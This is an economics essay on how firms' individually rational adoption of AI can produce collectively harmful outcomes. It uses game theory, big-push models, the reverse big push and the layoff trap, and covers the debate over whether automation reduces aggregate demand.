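# When individually rational AI adoption by firms produces collectively harmful outcomes

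## What makes a firm's sensible choice collectively harmful

In a collective action problem, each member of a group does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. In overfishing, the textbook case, a boat that holds back mostly leaves fish for the other boats. Competition over artificial intelligence (AI) can take the same form, even if no firm is foolish or malicious. A company that hands its call centre to an AI system, or skips some of the testing before it launches one, may raise its own profit. If all its competitors do the same, it loses its advantage over them, and any damage to customers' spending, the supply of trained staff or public trust grows with each firm that joins in.

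Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players (here, firms), choices open to each player, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is how well a player does, which for a firm can be read as yearly profit in millions of dollars. Most of the argument needs only two firms with two choices each. Each firm can automate, which stands here for any of the tempting moves (replacing staff, cutting costs, relaxing a safeguard), or it can restrain itself and carry on as before.

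### A choice that pays whatever the rival does

In this first table, each cell gives firm A's profit and then firm B's.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A earns 3 by restraining and 4 by automating. If B automates, A earns 1 by restraining and 2 by automating. A earns 1 more by automating in either case, so automating is its *dominant strategy*, the choice that is best for a firm whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both automate and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both restrained.

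This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which all players end up worse off by following their dominant strategies than they would through joint restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners, each of whom does better to confess whatever the other does. The payoffs above come from an everyday version by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) in *Evolution and the social contract*. Two very tired men sit in a rowboat, each with his own pair of oars. Both would rather get home than camp on the near shore, but each prefers not to row, whatever the other man does.

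If neither firm automates, each earns a profit of 3. Automating adds 1 to a firm's own profit and takes 2 from its rival's. That loss of 2 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not enter the firm's own profit. Each decision to automate therefore lowers the firms' combined profit by 1, but the firm making it considers only its own gain. When both automate, each gains 1 and loses 2, which leaves it with a profit of 2.

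A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Here the only equilibrium is the bad outcome, in which both firms automate. A firm that returns to restraint alone drops from 2 to 1. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm can move from 3 to 4 by automating. Better information about the rival would not help, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the reasoning requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still automate.

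### A choice that pays only because the rival makes it

Now suppose both firms' human teams depend on software from a small supplier that needs two customers to keep its prices low. While both firms buy from it, the human teams outperform the AI. If one firm leaves, the other has to cover the supplier's costs alone, and it loses some customers to the firm that left.

| | B restrains | B automates |
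|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A earns 4 by restraining and 3 by automating, so A restrains. If B automates, A earns 1 by restraining and 2 by automating, so A automates. Neither firm has a dominant strategy any more, and the game has two Nash equilibria: both firms restrain and earn 4 each, or both automate and earn 2 each. This is an *assurance game*, in which restraint is best for a firm that expects the others to restrain. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), Skyrms credits that name to a 1967 article by Amartya Sen. The game is also commonly called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In the rowboat example, the men now sit side by side with one oar each, and the boat turns in circles if only one of them rows.

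The bad outcome is the same in both tables: both firms automate and earn 2 each. An observer who saw only this outcome could not tell which game the firms were playing. But the firms stay there for different reasons, as A's expectations about B show. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's restraint. In the assurance game, A earns an average of 1 + 3*p* from restraint and 2 + *p* from automation, so A restrains if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the averages are 1 + 2*p* and 2 + 2*p*, so A expects to earn exactly 1 more by automating, however much it trusts B to show restraint.

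Trust is harder to establish among more firms. Skyrms cites David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose ten firms face the payoffs above and a single defector spoils restraint for the rest. If a firm treats its nine rivals' choices as independent, it must think each rival about 93 percent likely to hold back before restraint becomes the better choice. An assurance game among many firms can therefore stay in the worse equilibrium for a long time, even though every firm would prefer the other one.

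### Two questions that tell the cases apart

Two questions distinguish most cases in the debate about AI. Would every firm prefer joint restraint to all of them automating? And would a firm hold back if it expected the others to? If the answer is yes to the first and no to the second, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint requires a lasting change to their payoffs. Yes to both suggests an assurance game, in which convincing firms that the others will hold back could be enough.

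This sorting has a small gap. Skyrms describes a third game, Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. The answer to both questions is yes here too, but the game does no harm because nobody defects. So an assurance game is a trap only if a firm that expects its rivals to automate prefers to automate too.

Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma above and assumes a 0.6 chance of another round after each one. He compares two policies, always defecting and "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Over the whole game, two tit-for-tat players get 7.5 each and two permanent defectors get 5 each. When a permanent defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector gets 7 and the tit-for-tat player gets 4. Each player therefore does best by choosing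 the same policy as the partner, which makes the repeated game an assurance game. With these payoffs, this is no longer true if the chance of another round falls below one half.

For firms, a "round" is roughly the time it takes rivals to notice a move and respond. Three large companies that watch each other closely may well be in the repeated game. In an industry of several hundred firms, the simple table is probably the better guide, because rivals will hardly notice one firm's defection and cannot punish it without also hurting the firms that cooperated.

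### Degrees of automation, and *Cooper and John*

Real firms mostly choose how much to automate, not whether to. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out a general version of the game for such choices. They were studying unemployment, and found two ingredients behind several quite different models in which an economy gets stuck at a low level of activity. One is a spillover, or externality, in which one player's choice affects another player's *payoff*. The other is strategic complementarity, a concept from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in which one player's choice affects another player's *best choice*. Choices are *strategic complements* when they become more attractive to one firm the more other firms make them.

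Both tables contain spillovers, since a rival's automation always lowers a firm's profit. Only the assurance game contains complementarity. There, the gain from automating is −1 while the rival restrains and +1 once the rival has automated. In the prisoner's dilemma it is +1 both times. (The "big push" theory of industrialisation, in which a modern factory pays only if other sectors modernise too, also rests on complementarity.)

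Complementarity does not guarantee that a good equilibrium exists. Cooper and John proved that it is necessary for several symmetric equilibria but not sufficient. For an industry to be able to settle at either a low or a high level of automation, a firm's response to its rivals must somewhere be at least one for one. If a firm automates 3 more tasks in a hundred whenever its rivals automate 10 more, the reactions shrink at every step and there is only one equilibrium. The reactions still have a multiplier effect. If cheaper AI would lead each firm on its own to automate 10 more tasks in a hundred, their reactions to each other raise the increase to about 14.

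Cooper and John use "coordination failure" for an economy stuck at a worse equilibrium because nobody gains by moving to a better one alone. They also show that where each player's action harms the others, all of them prefer the equilibrium with the least of that action, but would do better still with even less. An industry adopting AI could have both problems. Its firms might agree to move from a high-automation equilibrium to a low one and still automate more than is best for them jointly, because each firm's automation would still harm the others.

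### Harms that firms welcome, and plain mistakes

Some harmful uses of AI fail the first question, and the best-documented case is pricing algorithms, which adjust a seller's prices automatically. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after the software became widely available there in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden breaks in pricing behaviour. They used decisions at brand headquarters to separate the software's effect from differences between the stations that adopted it and those that didn't. Where two or three stations shared a market, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted. For two-station markets, the working-paper version reports no change in margins when one station adopted and a 28 percent rise when both did.

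Drivers paid for that. The stations had no reason to wish the software away, since joint restraint would have left them worse off. American tenants have made a similar complaint about housing, accusing landlords of fixing rents through RealPage's revenue-management software, according to Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*. A federal court has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The harm in such cases comes from coordination among sellers, whereas in the two tables it comes from a lack of coordination.

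Firms can be caught in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the public, as ordinary price competition shows. Competing shops would all prefer high prices, but each gains by cutting its own price whatever the others do, and their customers pay less as a result. Similarly, if AI lowers costs and competition passes the savings on to buyers, firms may regret the race while the public gains from it. Calling an outcome *collectively* harmful therefore requires showing both that the firms lose and that nobody else gains enough to make up for it.

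Mistakes about what AI can do are a separate problem. A firm that dismisses its support staff because it expects to save $10 million, then spends $12 million repairing the AI's errors, loses money because its forecast was wrong. It would have lost the same amount if no rival had automated. In the prisoner's dilemma, both firms forecast correctly and still end up at 2. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a firm may buy a technology it privately considers overrated just because its competitors are buying it.

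### From Marx to AI

The idea that competition forces firms' hands is much older than game theory. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, wrote that long working hours did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because competition acts on each one through "external coercive laws". His evidence included a petition of 1863 in which 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, Josiah Wedgwood & Sons among them, asked for a law on the employment of children. They deplored the evils of the trade, they said, but no "scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" could prevent them. That is close to a prisoner's dilemma as seen by the players. (One may wonder a little about motives, since these were owners of extensive potteries and a legal limit might have weighed more heavily on their smaller competitors.)

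Marx also reported that cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed among themselves to shorten working time, for a period that ended in November 1871. The wealthier manufacturers used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers, who then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day.

Marx's *Capital Vol. III Part III* describes a sequence with new machinery that recurs in arguments about AI. The first firm to use a cheaper method sells at the old market price and keeps the savings as extra profit. As the method spreads, the price falls, the remaining firms have to adopt it too, and the rate of profit falls for all of them. Economists still dispute whether profit rates tend to fall in this way. In Marx's account the goods also get cheaper, so buyers gain something that can be weighed against the owners' loss.

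John Maynard Keynes pointed out that wages are both a cost to the firm that pays them and the income workers use to buy what firms sell. In a recent economic model of AI layoffs, each firm keeps the whole saving from automating a job but bears only part of the resulting loss of customers' spending. The political writer John Ganz, in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), called the model Marx's coercive competition in the language of conventional economics, though he thought the mechanism was closer to Keynes. He also recalled the economist James Crotty's notion of competitively coerced investment, in which companies invest heavily in projects they doubt because holding back while rivals spend seems even riskier.

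Ganz treats Crotty's case and the layoff model as one phenomenon, but they differ in whether a firm would hold back if its rivals did. At least as Ganz describes it, a company in Crotty's position might gladly keep its money if it were sure its rivals would keep theirs. In the layoff model, once there are enough competitors and automating is frictionless, a firm automates even if none of its rivals do.

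## When automating pays only because others automate

A firm that would keep its staff in a busy market may be unable to afford them in a slow one. Suppose a town's design studio employs ten salaried specialists. It pays them even in slack months, so it needs a steady flow of clients, many of whom live on wages from other local employers. If those employers replace their staff with AI, the studio loses business and may have to do the same. Its owner automates only because the others did, and would have earned more if nobody had. Development economists used the same mechanism in reverse to explain why poor countries have trouble industrializing.

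### The big push

In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe*, Rosenstein-Rodan (1943) was planning for a region where about a quarter of the population had too little work or none. Suppose 20,000 of these people leave the land for a large shoe factory. Their wages would be enough to buy nearly all the shoes, but they would spend some of the money on other things, so the factory would need other customers and might fail. Now suppose a million people work in a range of industries that make what workers buy. Each industry's wages then pay for the other industries' products. Rosenstein-Rodan concluded that a single body should plan the new industries together, like "one huge firm or trust". Economists call such a coordinated start a *big push*.

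The argument needs one more element, which Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) identified in *Industrialization and the Big Push*. The following numbers fit their model. Each sector of an economy has 100 workers, who each make one unit by hand and earn a wage of 1. A factory needs 20 workers just to operate, however much it produces, and each of its other workers makes two units. It cannot charge more than 1 per unit, because hand producers would undercut it. Factory work is unpleasant, so the factory has to pay a wage of 1.5.

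If only one sector builds a factory, the factory can sell 100 units at a price of 1, because that is all people can afford. It needs 50 workers to make them and 20 for overhead, so at a wage of 1.5 it pays 105 in wages and loses 5. If every sector builds a factory, each employs 80 workers to make 160 units and 20 for overhead. Each factory then pays 150 in wages and earns 10, and the workers' higher pay and the owners' profits are enough to buy everything produced. The economy therefore has two equilibria, one with factories in every sector and one with none.

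The trap depends on the extra pay. If factory workers earned only 1, a lone factory would make a profit of 30, so there would be no trap. Raising the overhead to 60 workers would make a lone factory lose 10, but this would not create a trap either, because each factory would lose 20 if every sector built one. When a factory affects other sectors only through its profits, a loss-making factory makes everyone's customers poorer, so a project that loses money alone also loses money when every sector adopts it. The wage premium changes this because even a factory that loses money raises workers' spending. This kind of trap requires a firm to support other firms' sales in some way that does not show up in its own profit, such as through its payroll.

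### A big push in reverse

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) applies this reasoning to law practices, design studios, accounting offices and similar firms in one region. The firms all use the same AI model already, but they organize work around it differently. A firm can keep a team of specialists who work with the AI (augmentation) or let the AI take over the team's tasks (automation). The team draws salaries whether or not clients come. The AI supplier, which is outside the region, charges by use, so an automated firm pays only as orders arrive.

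Each line of business has one established firm, and customers spend a fixed amount *M* on it per year. After paying the AI supplier, the firm keeps a share of each sales dollar, its margin. Call the margin *b*<sub>H</sub> with a human team and *b*<sub>A</sub> without one, and let *K* be the yearly payroll of a full team. If automation saves all of that payroll, the two profits are:

- with a team: *b*<sub>H</sub>*M* − *K*
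- automated: *b*<sub>A</sub>*M*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from keeping the team, κ*M* − *K*, where κ is the difference between the margins. (If automation saves only part of the payroll, *K* is just that part.) With the team, the firm earns κ more on every dollar of sales but pays a fixed *K*, so the team pays for itself only if the market *M* is larger than *K*/κ.

The size of the market, *M*(*x*), depends on the share *x* of firms that keep their teams. Suppose for now that wages are fixed and the firms' owners live elsewhere. Then *M*(*x*) equals the spending of clients outside the region plus the part of local wages that workers spend locally, which is proportional to *x*. The gain from keeping a team becomes κ*M*(*x*) − *K*, which rises as more firms keep theirs.

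This leaves three cases. If the gain from keeping a team is positive even when all other firms have automated, every firm keeps its team. If it is negative even when all other firms have teams, every firm automates. In between, a team makes money if the other firms have teams but loses money if they have automated, so both outcomes are equilibria. Banerjee and Wang call this middle case the reverse big push.

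Take a team payroll of 1, in millions of dollars, and margins of 0.8 with a team and 0.3 without. Outside clients spend 1.7 on each line of business, and workers spend 60 percent of their wages locally. The market is then worth 1.7 + 0.6 = 2.3 if all firms keep their teams and 1.7 if none do. A single firm is too small to change the market, so its profits are:

| | All others keep teams | All others automate |
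|---|---|---|
| **Keep a team** | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| **Automate** | 0.69 | 0.51 |

When other firms keep their teams, a firm earns 0.8 × 2.3 − 1 = 0.84 by keeping its own and 0.3 × 2.3 = 0.69 by automating. Once every firm has automated, each earns 0.51 and would earn only 0.36 if it alone rebuilt its team. This is an assurance game, because every firm prefers the outcome in which all keep their teams, but none can restore it alone.

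Banerjee and Wang prove that firms always rank the outcomes this way when both are equilibria, and the table shows why. An automated firm does better when other firms keep their teams than when they automate (0.69 against 0.51), because it has more customers. When it is an equilibrium for all firms to keep their teams, a firm does even better by keeping its own team too.

### The tipping share, and better AI

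With these numbers, the gain from keeping a team is 0.5 × (1.7 + 0.6*x*) − 1, or 0.3*x* − 0.15, which is zero when half the firms have teams. If more than half do, keeping or rebuilding a team pays and the share grows, while if fewer do, automating pays and the share falls. One half is therefore the tipping share. It is an unstable equilibrium, since a small change in either direction leads to a larger one.

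If the AI gets slightly better at working without a team, so that the automated margin rises from 0.30 to 0.32, the gain becomes 0.48 × (1.7 + 0.6*x*) − 1, which is zero at about *x* = 0.64. Among firms with teams, a lone automator still earns less than the others (0.74 against 0.84), so the good equilibrium survives. But a region where 60 percent of firms have teams, which would previously have returned to full teams, now declines toward none, even if the AI never improves again.

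Larger improvements change the game itself. In the next table, profit with teams everywhere is 0.84 in every row.

| Automated margin | Gain from a team if all others automate | Gain from a team if all others keep theirs | Profit if all automate | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.34 | teams only |
| 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.51 | both |
| 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.54 | both |
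| 0.40 | −0.32 | −0.08 | 0.68 | automation only |
| 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.31 | 0.85 | automation only |

As the automated margin rises, the same market can change from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma, and then reach an outcome that its firms prefer. When the margin is between about 0.21 and 0.37, all firms automating and all firms keeping their teams are both equilibria. At 0.40, a firm automates even if all others keep their teams, and all firms end up with 0.68 instead of the 0.84 they would have had with teams. Above about 0.49, automation leaves the firms better off than teams did.

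Firms that would automate anyway can also push others to automate. Banerjee and Wang call automation "offensive" where the AI alone earns at least as good a margin as a team, and "defensive" where firms turn to it only because the market has shrunk. Suppose 40 percent of the firms in the example automate offensively, whatever the others do. The other 60 percent have the automated margin of 0.32. Even if they all kept their teams, the share of teams in the region would be 0.60, below the tipping share of 0.64, so they automate too.

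### What separates this from the layoff model

The layoff model comes from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They start from the same loss of customers' spending but find that automating is each firm's dominant strategy once there are enough competitors. In their model, rivals' automation reduces a firm's revenue by the same amount however much that firm has automated, so it lowers the firm's profit without affecting how much the firm chooses to automate. They call this the mirror image of the big push and add that it is not a coordination failure that communication could resolve.

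In Banerjee and Wang's model, a lost dollar of sales costs a firm with a team 80 cents and an automated firm 30 cents. When a firm automates, its layoffs shrink the market, which hurts firms with teams more and so gives them more reason to automate. This difference in margins, κ, makes the firms' choices strategic complements. If κ were zero, layoffs would still reduce everyone's sales, but each firm would automate to save its payroll, whatever the others did.

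Besides a positive κ, the change in the market has to be large enough to reverse a firm's decision. The gain from a team must be negative when all other firms have automated and positive when they all have teams. At an automated margin of 0.40, κ is still positive and the choices are still complements, but a firm does better by automating whatever the others do. Banerjee and Wang place the layoff model's outcome in this range, where the demand effect is too weak to outweigh a firm's private reasons to automate.

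In the reverse big push, a government could bring the teams back with a temporary transfer from automated firms to firms with teams. If automating paid regardless of what other firms did, a tax or subsidy to prevent it would have to be permanent.

### How expectations can decide the outcome

A firm can tell from the tipping share which choice pays today. But a firm that dismisses its specialists cannot quickly rehire them, so it also has to consider the market over the next few years. In Banerjee and Wang's model, each firm can reorganize only at random dates. Suppose a firm can reorganize every five years on average, switching is free, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year.

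Suppose 40 percent of studios have teams, which is below the tipping share of one half. An automated studio that rebuilds its team now loses money at first. If it expects other studios to rebuild whenever they get the chance, it expects the share with teams to pass one half within a year and reach 78 percent after five years. The later gains outweigh the early losses, so it rebuilds. If it expects the others to automate, it expects the share to fall to 15 percent after five years. Rebuilding would then lose money throughout, so it stays automated. Either expectation comes true if all studios share it.

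With these numbers, both paths are possible from any starting share between one sixth and five sixths. Outside that range, the inherited share determines which path the economy takes. The range is wide because firms here can reorganize fairly often relative to how heavily they discount the future. More impatient firms would pay more attention to today's market, and the range would shrink towards the tipping share. *History vs. Expectations* (Krugman, 1989) used a trade model to show that an economy's parameters determine how much history and expectations each matter.

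The slightly better AI, with an automated margin of 0.32, makes a self-fulfilling decline possible even while every firm still has its team. A firm would give up a profitable team because it expects the market to be too small to support the team in a few years.

If integrating the AI and recruiting and training a new team together cost more than about 1.2 years of a team's payroll (at the original margin of 0.30), the range in which both paths are possible disappears. Firms are then more likely to stay where they are, even if that is the bad equilibrium.

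### Which equilibrium firms choose

The theory of self-fulfilling expectations doesn't explain how firms come to expect the same thing. Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, found that small, continual shocks can close this gap. In their model, people choose between manufacturing, which pays better the more people work in it, and cottage production, which pays a constant amount. They can change sectors only at random dates. If conditions are fixed, many self-fulfilling paths are possible.

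Now suppose the price of oil moves randomly from day to day, and at $1,000 a barrel everyone prefers cottage production whatever others do. At $999, a worker knows that the price could easily reach $1,000 before the next chance to switch, and that others would then leave manufacturing, so the worker leaves at $999. Because everyone knows this, leaving is also best at $998. The same reasoning works upwards from very low prices, where manufacturing is the better choice whatever others do. Frankel and Pauzner prove that the two lines of reasoning meet, so every combination of oil price and sector sizes has exactly one outcome, even if the random price changes are tiny.

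The proof needs shocks that come constantly, persist for a while, and could eventually make either choice dominant. Frankel and Burdzy later extended the result to seasonal shocks and to shocks that fade, in *Shocks and Business Cycles*.

Banerjee and Wang apply this to teams and AI. When firms can reorganize very often and at no cost, they settle on the *risk-dominant* choice, which here is the one that pays better if half of the other firms keep teams and half automate. At that point the market in the example is worth 2.0. A firm earns 0.8 × 2.0 − 1 = 0.60 with a team and, if the automated margin is 0.30, 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60 without one. At a margin of 0.32, automating earns 0.64, more than keeping a team. Firms in the region would therefore switch to automation as soon as the margin passed 0.30, although teams everywhere would remain an equilibrium up to about 0.37 and would pay every firm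 more.

I would not lean on the exact switching point. It assumes that firms can reorganize freely and often, which poorly describes firms that have to recruit and train specialists. When reorganization is slower, the inherited share of teams still matters. Frankel and Pauzner also concede that people in their model have to make complicated calculations, trust others to do the same, and agree on fine details of the economy. The more robust lesson is that firms may abandon a better equilibrium well before it ceases to exist.

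### Flexible wages and local owners

The analysis so far assumes fixed wages. If specialists' pay falls when firms automate, a lone firm can rebuild its team more cheaply, though workers also have less to spend. Banerjee and Wang find that both equilibria can still exist in this case, but over a narrower range of technologies. In the example, the bad equilibrium disappears if local pay falls by more than 15 percent once all firms have automated, because a rebuilt team would then cost less than the 0.85 that the extra margin is worth in a market of 1.7. The trap therefore requires an elastic labor supply, meaning that most specialists would leave the trade or the region before accepting much lower pay.

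When a firm's owners live elsewhere, the payroll that automation saves leaves the region as dividends. Local owners spend part of it in the region, and in the layoff model such spending brings automation closer to the level that is best for the firms jointly. But Banerjee and Wang find that the trap can arise at any level of local ownership, because an automated firm still sends more of each sales dollar to the AI supplier than one that hasn't automated. Under certain conditions, local ownership even widens the range in which both equilibria exist.

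A wider range is not necessarily worse. If residents owned all the firms in the example and spent 60 percent of their profits locally, both outcomes would be equilibria at automated margins between about 0.33 and 0.49, instead of between 0.21 and 0.37. Local ownership would therefore remove the bad equilibrium at a margin of 0.30 or 0.32, and restore the good one at 0.40, where firms with outside owners could not sustain it.

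### How plausible the premises are

Banerjee and Wang's most demanding assumption is that a team raises the quality of the service by proportionally more than it raises AI costs per job. Customers spend the same total on a firm either way, so better quality brings a higher price per job and fewer jobs, leaving revenue unchanged. The team's only advantage is therefore a smaller AI bill. In the example, if the other firms have teams, an automated firm would pay the AI supplier 1.61 a year, while a firm with a team would pay 0.46. Keeping the team pays only because this saving of 1.15 exceeds the payroll of 1.

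In general, teams can be an equilibrium in this model only if automating adds more to a firm's AI bill than it saves in wages. An accounting office whose AI fees would be 5 percent of sales after automating could meet that condition only if it saved less than 5 percent of sales in wages. Fees matter so much because established firms compete with sellers of raw AI output, who charge no more than the AI costs them. Cheaper AI doesn't help, since it lowers everyone's prices in proportion. In a different model, where teams also brought in more business, a similar trap might arise with much lower fees.

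There can be more than one equilibrium only if firms are also fairly alike. Suppose keeping a team costs some firms more than others, with the extra costs spread evenly over a range. In the example, if that range is wider than 30 percent of a team's payroll, there is only one equilibrium. The firms' tipping points are then so spread out that one firm's automation doesn't lead enough others to automate. This fails Cooper and John's condition that the response to other firms must somewhere be at least one for one.

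Finally, the bad equilibrium requires automation to drain spending from the local economy. If displaced workers replaced more than half of their lost earnings and kept spending them locally, a lone firm in the example could profitably rebuild its team, and the bad equilibrium would vanish. It would also vanish if the AI supplier were local and all its fees became local income, spent like wages. Automation would then enlarge the market, which would be worth about 2.9 if every firm automated and 2.6 if every firm kept its team.

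Assuming that the supplier's fees leave the local economy is reasonable for a single town but much less so for a whole country, and including the supplier changes the assessment of harm. Banerjee and Wang show that teams give the highest combined surplus of workers and firm owners whenever both equilibria exist, but this total excludes the supplier. When all firms in the example automate, each loses 0.33 in profit and pays the supplier 0.73 more. If more than about 45 percent of those extra fees were profit, the supplier would gain more than the firms lose. The calculation counts no loss for the dismissed specialists because the model's fixed wage leaves them indifferent between working and not working, although many real specialists would presumably prefer to keep their jobs.

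Evidence from an actual big push points to the same difficulty. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American regional development program. They estimate that its direct investments raised national manufacturing productivity enough to justify their cost, but that losses in the rest of the country offset the further gains from industry clustering in the region.

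## Whether the lost wages really leave the economy

Money that leaves a town as AI fees may still stay in the country, where the supplier's staff and shareholders can spend it. Many economists therefore doubt that layoffs could leave a national economy short of customers.

Wages lost to layoffs could leave the economy if the owners who gain from the layoffs spend less of that money than the workers would have, and no other spending makes up the difference. Firms' sales would then fall.

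The layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reduces this to two amounts per job. Suppose ten firms together employ 100 people at $100 a day, and AI can do each job for $80. The cost saving per task, *s*, is the difference of $20. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, and a displaced worker makes up 30 percent of the lost wage through other work or benefits. The demand loss per task is then

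ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35,

where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the income replacement rate. The firm that dismisses a worker keeps the whole $20 and bears a tenth of the loss, or $3.50. Each firm therefore automates whatever the others do, and together they lose $15 a day on every job.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, an essay along these lines moved share prices. Citrini Research, which publishes a popular finance newsletter, and the investor Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 share index falls 38 percent, and formerly well-paid borrowers default on their mortgages (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday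 essay*). The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" (OODA Loop, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*).

Most people in the dispute had a commercial interest in it. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, used the attention to call for a tax on windfall gains from AI. The strategist Joachim Klement remarked that gurus with bearish newsletters earn more than people who sell useful information (Cingari, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, 2026). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wrote its rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), for its institutional clients. Critics also noted that hiring data showed no collapse, but the essay was about 2028, so its reasoning matters more here than current data.

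### New work and lower pay

In the past, technology that destroyed jobs also led to new ones. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made this case in May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, reported. George blamed the fear of mass unemployment on the "lump-of-labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. By his count, the spreadsheet cost America about a million bookkeepers and brought 1.5 million financial analysts. (His firm has billions invested in AI, and would suffer if the public came to see AI as a job killer.)

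New analyst jobs support firms' sales whether or not former bookkeepers fill them. How much they help depends on how soon they come and how well they pay. In the example, the trap disappears if displaced workers recover more than 60 percent of their wages, because the demand loss is then smaller than the $20 saving. If they earn more than before, each layoff adds to sales, and firms automate too little because most of the extra spending goes to their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this possibility, but they cite research that found large, lasting earnings losses among workers displaced in the past.

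The amount of new work that automation creates is often an assumption of the model, not a result. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share of income settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks and at about 60 percent if new tasks offset automation. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that cannot fully insure against losing income. In this model, automation lowers both consumption and the capital stock if reskilling goes badly and few people own the gains, but raises both under more favorable assumptions. Bayraktar places the current American economy near the boundary between these two outcomes.

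A more theoretical reply is that people would keep some work even if AI were better at everything. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht, 2026) gives an example in which AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. AI then gives up ten units of coding for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only one, so people have a comparative advantage in care. That guarantees them some work, but not a particular wage, and Albrecht grants that wages may fall. An employer is unlikely to pay a carer more than it would cost to have AI provide the same care.

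Lower wages also make automation less attractive, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether this is enough to stop it. In their model, a firm automates only if the number of competitors exceeds ℓ/*s*, the ratio of the demand loss to the saving. A wage cut shrinks the saving proportionally more than it shrinks the demand loss, so this threshold rises as wages fall. In the example, the ten firms would stop automating once the wage dropped to about $83. That cut is bearable only because the AI is expensive. If AI did the job for $30, the wage would have to fall to about $31. All 100 workers would still have jobs, but together they would earn about as much as if they had all been laid off. Above the threshold wage, competing firms still automate more than is best for them jointly.

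British output per head grew in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this precedent during the Citrini dispute. It supports only part of the argument, because workers did miss out on the gains for decades, but output kept growing, so demand didn't collapse.

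### Whether owners spend what they gain

Citrini's essay described AI's output as "Ghost GDP", which appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers. Many of its critics started from a rule of accounting. Albrecht answered that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone, who then consumes it or saves it. In Cingari's report, the macroeconomic analyst Gerard MacDonell appealed to Say's Law, the old principle that production generates the income needed to buy what is produced.

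The accounting is correct, and it rules out an economy in which output booms while nobody spends anything on it. But it doesn't determine how high output and income will be, since it also holds in a depression, when both are low.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, and the owners buy a total of 200 fish and coconuts a day, although the machines could supply 10,000. The money the owners spend is still income to somebody.

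His numerical example is less extreme about preferences. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. AI cuts labor's share of income from 60 percent to 5, so average spending per extra dollar drops from 62 cents to 23.5. Cheaper goods raise the spending that doesn't depend on income from 38 to 40. Since output has to equal spending, it falls from 38/0.38 = 100 to 40/0.765, or about 52. With these numbers, output would shrink even if labor's share only fell to 57 percent. That drop seems too small to shrink output, and it does so here because this version of the model has no investment.

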